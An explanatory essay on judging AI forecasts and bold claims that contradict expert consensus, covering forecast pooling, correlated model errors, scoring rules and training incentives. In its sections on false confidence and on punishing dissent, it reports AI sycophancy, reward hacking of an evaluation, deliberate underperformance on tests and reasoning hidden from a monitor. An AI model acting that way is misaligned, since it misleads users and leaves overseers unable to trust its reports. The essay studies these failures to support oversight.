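Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how much weight an AI's forecasts deserved next to market prices. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, sends several AI agents to search the news and combines what they conclude. For two sets of questions, the researchers calculated which mixture of the AI's forecast and the market price would have had the lowest Brier score. They scored each mixture on questions that they had left out when choosing the weights:

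| | AI alone | Market alone | Mixture | Weight on the AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone, so an overseer who ignored the AI because the market had a better record would have lost accuracy. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found the same with human forecasters, whose stated probabilities improved accuracy when added to market prices.

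On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. But there were only 76 of these questions, and the AI may already have used the price, which would explain why adding it didn't help. The AI's score of 0.075 matches that of a version that could see the price, while a version that couldn't see it scored 0.085.

A weight of one third is an average over 1,610 forecasts from 322 markets, and the AI's forecast and the market price were probably close on most of them. That average may not apply when the market price implies a 3% chance, and *TimeSeek*'s results for near-certain markets suggest that the AI deserved less weight there. Stronger systems may now deserve more.

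Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge toward 50%. Extremizing their system's forecasts with an exponent of about 1.73 improved its Brier score on a larger set of questions from 0.114 to 0.108. This correction should come before pooling. Correcting the AI's 90% first gives 98%, and averaging that with the experts' 3% gives 35%, whereas correcting the pooled 32% gives 21%. But a correction that works on ordinary questions may be wrong for contrarian claims, where the AI might be overconfident instead.

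The overseer also has to decide whether to show the AI the consensus first. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 fairly small language models predict company earnings, either directly or as an adjustment to the analysts' average forecast. Starting from the average raised the share of predictions that fell within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but made the predictions less accurate. In Alur and colleagues' tests, seeing the price improved accuracy. An overseer can get both an independent forecast and an informed one by asking before the AI sees the consensus, recording the answer, and asking again afterward. The first forecast is the one to pool with the experts' view, because the second already contains it.

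### Ten copies of one model

Averaging several runs of a model improves its forecasts. In the AIA tests, the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.118 for a single run. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make.

If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of independent forecasts would:

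*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8 between them, ten copies of an AI are worth 1.2 independent forecasts, and a thousand are worth 1.25. Ten experts at 3% and one AI at 90% average 11%, but if an overseer counts ten copies of the AI separately, the average rises to 46.5%. The overseer should instead give the model one fixed weight, however many times someone runs it. The overseer also shouldn't count superforecasters separately from the experts if they took their 3% from the experts' published report.

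Combining different models works better than combining copies of one model, but only if the models are reasonably good and make different errors. In Douven's study, a simple statistical model that learned how to weight the 15 language models was more accurate than any one of them or the ordinary averages. Douven attributes the gain to the variety of their errors. Adding weak models can reduce accuracy. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

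When runs of the same model disagree, finding out why may work better than combining their forecasts with any formula. Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read ten forecasts and write a better one, but the result was less accurate than the plain average (0.117 against 0.114, where lower is better). The model tended to give outliers too much weight. A version that identified what the ten runs disagreed about, searched for the missing facts, and changed the average only when highly confident scored 0.1125. This is a small gain on one set of questions, but the procedure would also suit a dispute between an AI and a panel of engineers.

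### When superforecasters are the ones who are wrong

Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that nearly all the forecasters share, and forecasts of AI progress have had such an error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

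AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a survey from December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Problems until about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

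The bias isn't uniform, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey were close for most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

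Todd's misses are not independent either. He thinks a big reason for his own was that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. If a dozen forecasts all depended on this question, their failure is closer to one mistake than twelve. So the record shows that superforecasters were wrong about AI in this period, but it is weaker evidence that they will be wrong in the same direction next year.

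Even so, an overseer shouldn't use their uncorrected figure as the reference on such questions. Extremizing with the exponent of 1.32 would make matters worse by turning their 5% for AI solving a Millennium Problem this year into 2%. Agreement from an AI forecaster provides little reassurance, since the best AI forecasters also gave 5%, as Alexander noted. It is better to check how often similar forecasts came true. If six of 20 AI milestones that superforecasters rated at about 5% have happened, the overseer should start closer to 30% and allow for the possibility that the six had a common cause.

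A source with a steady bias can still be useful once the overseer knows the bias. Todd estimates that someone who took company leaders' "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Such a correction applies only to the kind of question it came from, so superforecasters' errors about benchmarks are no reason to raise their 3% forecast about an election.

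## When is a bold claim a sign that the AI has gone wrong?

The weight an AI earned in past disputes is a good guide only while the AI still works as it did then, and a claim that contradicts experts may be the first sign that it has changed. By the formula given earlier, the claim should lower an overseer's trust if the probability that a faulty AI would make it is higher than the probability experts give it of being true. To estimate the first probability, an overseer needs to know how AIs come to assert falsehoods with confidence.

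### Five causes of false confidence

An AI that makes a bold claim may be guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A guess can contradict experts by accident, without any reasoning about their view.

Sycophancy is another cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's published rules already discouraged this. OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

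Some false claims arise because an AI has exploited a flaw in how its work is scored. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write code for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions. Outside programmers tried one of the most impressive examples and found that it was about three times slower than the usual version. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results. The system kept whatever scored best, and a program that skips the work will usually outscore one that does it. An overseer should therefore be most suspicious of the highest-scoring results from such a system.

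Developers sometimes tell a model to dissent. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user that it was sceptical that six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. That week xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The instructions it then published were to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. An AI with such instructions will tend to contradict historians whether or not they are right, so its doubts are poor evidence against them.

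Deliberate deception is the hardest cause to document, because someone has to show that the model had the right answer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, comes close to showing this. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and a document implying that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In some runs, o3's written reasoning showed that it was getting questions wrong on purpose. Across a set of tests designed to tempt it, o3 took a covert action 13% of the time, and special training reduced this to 0.4%. These figures don't measure how often models deceive people in ordinary work, where the temptation is usually missing.

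### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* later read the whole conversation, which took about 300 hours over three weeks. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to be a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the idea. Together they developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects online payments, and that he should warn the authorities.

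Brooks hadn't finished high school and knew how unlikely this was. He asked ChatGPT for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. When the experts and agencies he wrote to didn't reply, it told him that his findings were so serious that a security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which hadn't seen his conversation with ChatGPT. Gemini estimated the chance that it was real at close to zero, and described the episode as a demonstration of how well a language model can produce convincing but false stories. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which conceded that the theory was not real.

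Gemini probably reached the right verdict mainly because it hadn't read the preceding weeks of enthusiasm, not because it was the better model. When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude the conversation from partway through and had them continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran automatic classifiers over 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with him. An overseer who receives a remarkable claim should ask for the transcript as well as the conclusion, and can run the same kind of check on it in minutes.

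### How much a confident answer is worth

AIs differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that deducts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance. When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm also takes the questions a model fails to get right and reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a plainer name.

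The table lists four of the firm's rates from October and November 2026, taken from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The last two columns give the chance that an answer is right, first on questions where the model knows 60% of the answers and then on harder ones where it knows 10%. Both columns are based on the assumption that the guessing rate stays the same.

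| Model | Guessing rate | Answer is right (knows 60%) | Answer is right (knows 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 72% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 75% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 93% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% | 74% |

On the harder questions, the same answer would probably be right if it came from Gemini 4 Argon and wrong if it came from GPT-6.2 Astra.

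The same goes for a yes-or-no claim that experts think has a 3% chance of being true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI knows the answer, and that when it guesses, it says yes half the time. If it guesses in 4% of the cases where it doesn't know, there is a 0.2% chance that it will assert the claim without knowing the answer, and an overseer who hears the claim should be about 93% confident in it. If it guesses in 59% of those cases, that chance rises to almost 3%, and the overseer should be only 49% confident. Both confidence levels are somewhat too high for real systems, which also make mistakes about things they seem to know.

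A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, which a model can achieve by declining to answer almost every question. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and scored 43 on the firm's main index. That index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which implies a guessing rate of over 70%.

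The rates also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The test also uses questions with known answers, and a model that declines to name an obscure treaty might still speculate freely about a water main. An overseer should therefore treat these rates as a starting point and also test the model on some unanswerable questions from their own field.

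### Tests an overseer can run

The easiest test is to ask again in a new conversation, without hinting at the first answer. If the answers vary, the AI is probably guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was about Kalai's birthday. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated how scattered the answers were across the groups. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the method rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 79% of the time. The method is useful but far from decisive, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, Grok would have repeated its doubts in each new conversation as long as its instructions stayed the same.

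Rewording the question helps expose sycophancy. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered math competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. If a model like that offered proofs for 60% of true statements, an unchecked proof from it would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Newer models are better at mathematics, but an overseer can still ask for a proof of the claim in one conversation and a proof of its opposite in another. If the model supplies both, neither counts as evidence until someone checks it.

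#### Logical consistency

An overseer who can't verify a claim directly can still check whether it is consistent with the AI's other statements. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this for superhuman systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine far stronger than any human could give opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which a record can't do. An AI system for bail decisions would sometimes release a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

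*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) extends the idea by measuring how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that a water main will burst this winter and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it won't. If the AI paid those prices for two contracts, each paying €1 if its outcome happens, a trader could sell it both for €1.30 and would have to pay back only €1. The paper found that forecasters with smaller contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores, so an overseer can learn something about a forecaster's accuracy years before the outcomes are known.

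If the AI's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that pass this test may still all be wrong. For example, an AI that reads every pressure gauge in the wrong units will make consistent predictions about which water mains will burst, even though they rest on incorrect readings.

#### Stating the consensus and explaining its mistake

An overseer can ask the AI what most experts believe, what their best evidence is, and where it thinks they went wrong. Sometimes this resolves the dispute by showing that the AI didn't know it was contradicting anyone, or was relying on an outdated guideline. If it did know, its explanation should include something that others can check. An explanation that depends on the experts' motives is a bad sign. In the gluon case, physicists could name the special alignments for which the usual argument fails. When experts didn't reply to Brooks,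 ChatGPT attributed their silence to surveillance, which gave him nothing to examine.

A bad explanation for a bold claim is stronger evidence that the AI has gone wrong than a good explanation is that it hasn't, because a good explanation may have little to do with why the AI made the claim. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

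#### Who gains if people believe it

Those who might benefit from a bold claim include the user, the developer, someone who planted text for the AI to read, and the AI itself if its score or deployment is at stake. Thinking about who benefits is a poor test on its own, because true claims benefit people too. For example, a pipe manufacturer's AI may be right that a main needs replacing.

An overseer can test whether the stakes are influencing an AI's answer by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems, and it got 99% of them right. When it had read documents implying that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills, it got 34% right. A gap that large can hardly be an accident, so finding one is strong evidence of a problem. However, newer models are better at recognising when they are being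 tested, and a model that does may give the same answers under both conditions, so finding no gap is only mildly reassuring.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking an unrelated model saved Brooks, and if such a model rejects a claim, that is a good reason to investigate. Its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those made by different companies.

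Suppose one AI has raised an overseer's credence in a contrarian claim from 3% to 33%, and a second AI then picks the same answer out of four. If the claim is true, the second AI has an 80% chance of picking it. If the claim is false and the AIs' errors are independent, the second AI has about a 7% chance of picking the same wrong answer (a 20% chance of being wrong, times a one in three chance of making the same error). Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the credence to 86%. But if the AIs' errors are correlated, so that the second AI is wrong half the time when the first one is and repeats the same error in 60% of those cases, its chance of picking the same wrong answer is 30%. The ratio is then 2.7, and the credence should rise only to 57%.

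The errors overlap because the models were largely trained on the same web pages and often on similar human ratings. Some developers also train their models on text generated by other companies' models, so models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. A better second opinion comes from a system that uses other data or another method, such as a physical simulation of the pipe. Agreement was much stronger evidence in the refutation of ETH because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems each supplied a proof, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on any bias the systems share.

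### What developers tell their models to do

An overseer can also compare an AI's behaviour with what its developer intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even if this puts it at odds with "official scientific or government bodies". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" and considers them a breach of honesty. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks with so many people that a small nudge could make opinion across a society more uniform.

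Anthropic's rule for values is nearly the opposite. Claude may explore unusual moral conclusions, but it should keep behaving conventionally. If a conclusion seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying, Claude should take that as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step looks.

A fair objection to this rule is that an AI with the common values of 1700 might have had to distrust a sound argument against slavery. The rule still seems right for now, mainly because it restricts what Claude does more than what it may say. People can take their time considering an unwelcome moral argument, but they may not be able to undo an action that an AI took because of a bad one.

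In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but when an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, its proof contradicted the widely accepted view. On most moral questions, the models were to set out the main views without taking a side, but to say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

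OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the new honesty standard as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The new text warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should tell people when it thinks they are making a mistake, and then let them decide. Both companies therefore let their models voice a good deal of disagreement but act on very little of it.

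Models don't follow these documents perfectly. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models' compliance with the Spec is in the mid-to-high 80s, and Anthropic acknowledges on its *Claude's Constitution* page that Claude may not always live up to the text. The rules also leave gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models from several developers on 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of them, and the paper linked the disagreements to flaws in OpenAI's Spec.

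Training a model to follow a written standard also makes its tone harder to interpret. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* points to signs that Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty on certain questions. If so, overseers can learn little about the evidence from Claude's hedging on those questions, as with Grok's scepticism.

A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that if developers give an AI complicated goals, people can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning. The same is true when an AI disagrees with experts. If a developer forbids the AI ever to contradict them, any contradiction is an unmistakable warning, but if the AI may do so for good reasons, an overseer has to examine those reasons each time, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

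### The cost of punishing dissent

If an AI were forbidden to contradict experts, any contradiction would be a clear warning to overseers, but the ban could also teach the AI to keep quiet about what it has found. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model to write code while a second model checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning and often kept cheating. Penalising a model for contradicting experts would work in the same way, even though contradiction isn't cheating, because a penalty for expressing a thought mostly changes what the model expresses.

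Suppose engineers give each of 1,000 water mains a 3% chance of bursting, and 30 are failing. An AI flags 80% of the failing mains and 5% of the sound ones, giving 24 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. At the costs and savings used earlier, digging at every alarm gains the company about €4.1 million. If the company penalises the AI for contradicting the engineers, and it stops reporting nine in ten of its alarms, the gain falls to about €0.4 million. A third of the remaining alarms are still correct, so a manager who looks only at the alarms would see no decline in their accuracy.

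The absence of an alarm also becomes less informative. Before the penalty, a main without an alarm had only a 0.6% chance of bursting. Afterwards it has a 2.8% chance, only slightly below the engineers' own estimate. But the company may well believe that the AI has cleared every main it didn't mention.

An overseer can investigate an AI's dissent without penalising it by keeping the results out of the AI's training unless they show that the claim was false or that the AI had no grounds for it. Rewarding models for admitting ignorance instead of guessing depends on how their answers are scored.

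OpenAI has tried to protect candour more directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault didn't reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. An overseer could ask for a similar report on whether the AI disagrees with the experts and has held anything back. Such a report can reveal concealment, but not an honest mistake, such as a misread gauge, that the model hasn't detected.

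## What do scoring rules and training rewards do to bold claims?

A scoring rule determines how much an AI gains when it contradicts experts and is right, and how much it loses when it is wrong. Take the AI at 90% and the experts at 3%. If the claim is true, the AI's Brier penalty is 0.1², or 0.010, and the experts' is 0.97², or 0.941, so the AI comes out 0.931 ahead. If the claim is false, the penalties are 0.810 and 0.001, and the AI ends up 0.809 behind. It therefore beats the consensus on average only if claims like this come true more often than

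0.809 / (0.931 + 0.809) = 46.5%

Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true frequency scores better in the long run, so a forecast of 90% beats one of 3% only when the true frequency is above their midpoint, 46.5%.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the AI gains ln(0.9/0.03), or 3.40, on the experts if it is right and loses ln(0.97/0.1), or 2.27, if it is wrong, which puts the break-even point at 40%. The table shows how often claims must come true for an AI to beat experts who say 3%:

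| AI's figure | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.5% | 23% |
| 90% | 46.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 51% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 51% | 66% |

When the AI states 90% confidence, the logarithmic score is the easier one for it, because that score heavily penalizes the experts for giving only 3% to something true. At 99.9%, it penalizes the AI's own mistakes more. An AI that said 100% and was wrong once would have an infinitely bad score, whatever it did afterwards.

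### Why a proper rule has no view on boldness

Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true credence. If an AI's credence is *p* and it reports *q*, its expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the AI is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is the same for overstating as for understating by the same amount. The formula doesn't include the experts' opinion. An AI adds 0.76 to its expected penalty if it has a credence of 90% and reports 3% to fit in, or if it has a credence of 3% and reports 90% to stand out.

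Bold claims make an AI's score swing more relative to the experts' score. Under the Brier score, an AI that says 90% when experts say 85% gains about 0.01 on them if it is right and loses about 0.09 if it is wrong. When the experts say 3%, it gains about 0.93 or loses about 0.81. A few such disputes can therefore decide who looks better over a short period.

### When only the winner gets a prize

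A proper scoring rule keeps a forecaster honest only if she cares about the score itself. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers usually reward the top-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone according to their scores. Suppose two forecasters believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of the prize and raises her expected Brier penalty by only about 0.02.

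In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler show that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

A contest can even reward an AI for a contrarian claim that exaggerates the chance of an outcome it thinks is unlikely. Suppose 50 AIs compete to predict whether a water main will burst, and all of them put the chance at 3%. If they all report 3% and a random draw breaks the tie, each has a 2% chance of winning. An AI that reports 90% instead wins outright if the main bursts, so its chance of winning rises to 3%, even though its expected Brier penalty rises from 0.03 to 0.79.

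Some people play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Competitions can also reward excessive caution. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may improve its chance of winning by reporting more moderate probabilities than it believes, however many events there are. A leaderboard can therefore encourage weaker systems to overstate their confidence and the strongest to understate theirs.

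Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest unless it picks the winner partly at random. They propose a lottery for each event, in which forecasters who score better than their rivals are more likely to win. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no serious competition that has used this method, and think the randomness is an important reason.

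Trading profit creates a different incentive. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the example of a forecaster who says 90% when the market price implies 50% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is less accurate than the price, yet anyone who acts on it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60. For a trader who buys 2 × (forecast − price) contracts, their result comes to this, before trading costs:

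expected profit = Brier advantage over the market + (forecast − price)²

Suppose an AI gives a claim a 90% chance, the market gives it 3%, and such claims come true 10% of the time. The AI's expected squared error is 0.64 higher than the market's. Subtracting that from the squared gap between the two forecasts, 0.76, leaves the trader an expected profit of about 12 cents. The bet is profitable on average if such claims come true more than 3% of the time, whereas the AI beats the market on accuracy only if they come true more than 46.5% of the time. Profit therefore rewards an AI for being on the right side of the price, even when its 90% would badly mislead an overseer who read it as a probability.

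Gu and colleagues also found this when they simulated trading on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. One version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market but earned a return of 17%. Bets based on Gemini 3's and Claude Opus's forecasts won about as often when the forecast was far from the market price as when it was near, but bets based on GPT-5.2's and Grok 4.1's forecasts won much less often as the gap grew. This gives overseers reason to discount large disagreements more heavily from some AIs than from others.

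### Looking well informed

Forecasters also care about their reputations. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model a forecaster who wants clients to think she has good private information. Suppose everyone's starting estimate is 100, her own evidence points to 120, and she trusts both equally, so her honest forecast is 110. If she reports 110, clients who expect honesty will infer that her evidence pointed to 120, and will later judge her by how close 120 was to the outcome. She expects the outcome to be about 110, so she wants them to infer that her evidence pointed there. She therefore reports 105, halfway between her honest forecast and the starting estimate.

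Moving a forecast toward the starting estimate stops working once clients expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts are then no longer biased toward that estimate, but they are less precise than honest ones would be. Their model of a winner-takes-all contest instead predicts exaggeration, because a forecaster who names an outcome far from the starting estimate will share the prize with fewer rivals if that outcome occurs. They report that the errors of real professional forecasters fit the contest model.

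An AI company faces both pressures. It has reason to train a model toward consensus or vagueness if it fears headlines about a foolish claim, and toward boldness if it needs to stand out from competitors.

### Right about the extremes, wrong about the rest

In 2010 Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang asked whether people who correctly predict surprising events are good forecasters. According to an account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes were less accurate overall, and the one with the most such successes had "by far, the worst forecasting record".

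Sung Won Sohn, for example, was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a single signal do so often. Suppose 90 careful AIs and 10 reckless ones consider a true claim, and each careful AI has a 20% chance of asserting it and each reckless one a 50% chance. On average, 18 careful AIs and five reckless ones will assert it, so a correct bold call raises the chance that an AI is reckless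 from 10% to 22%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, confirmation of a surprising claim restored trust in the AI, but there a reliable source always asserted the claim if it was true, whereas careful forecasters fail to predict most extreme events.

Three years of surveys is a small sample. Denrell and Fang also compared success at extreme forecasts with overall accuracy, so an economist with a poor overall record could still be worth hearing in disputes. The finding is mainly a reason for an overseer not to treat one famous success as grounds for trusting an AI.

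A company can create the same illusion by checking forecasts only after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) observes that this makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy. An AI that gives every water main a 90% chance of bursting gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on the mains that burst. But if only 3% of all mains burst, its score over all of them is a very poor 0.79.

### Grading answers right or wrong

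Scoring matters even more in training, because training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely in future. Most tests of AI systems give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

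Rewarding correct answers without penalizing confident errors doesn't push an AI toward contrarian claims as such. If it agrees with the experts that a claim has a 3% chance of being true, its best guess is that the claim is false. The problem arises on open-ended questions, where the most likely of many answers may have only a 15% chance of being right, and on close calls. An AI that is 51% confident the experts are wrong gets the highest expected reward by saying so with as little hedging as if it were 99% confident, and the overseer can't tell how confident it actually is.

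Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an AI whose chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

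Ideally the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm varies with the user and the task. A water company can calculate the harm. Digging to inspect a main gains €190,000 if the main is failing and loses €10,000 if it isn't, so the penalty for a false alarm should be 1/19 of a point, which gives the familiar 5% threshold. Replacing a main without inspecting it saves the €10,000 inspection if the main is failing and wastes €790,000 if it isn't, so the penalty for wrongly recommending this should be 79 points.

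A high threshold can suppress claims that are probably right. With *t* at 90%, an AI that is 80% sure the engineers are wrong can expect a higher score if it keeps quiet. The overseer can ask the same question at several thresholds to hear such claims and to estimate roughly how confident the AI is from where it stops answering. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing models this way, by comparing their accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

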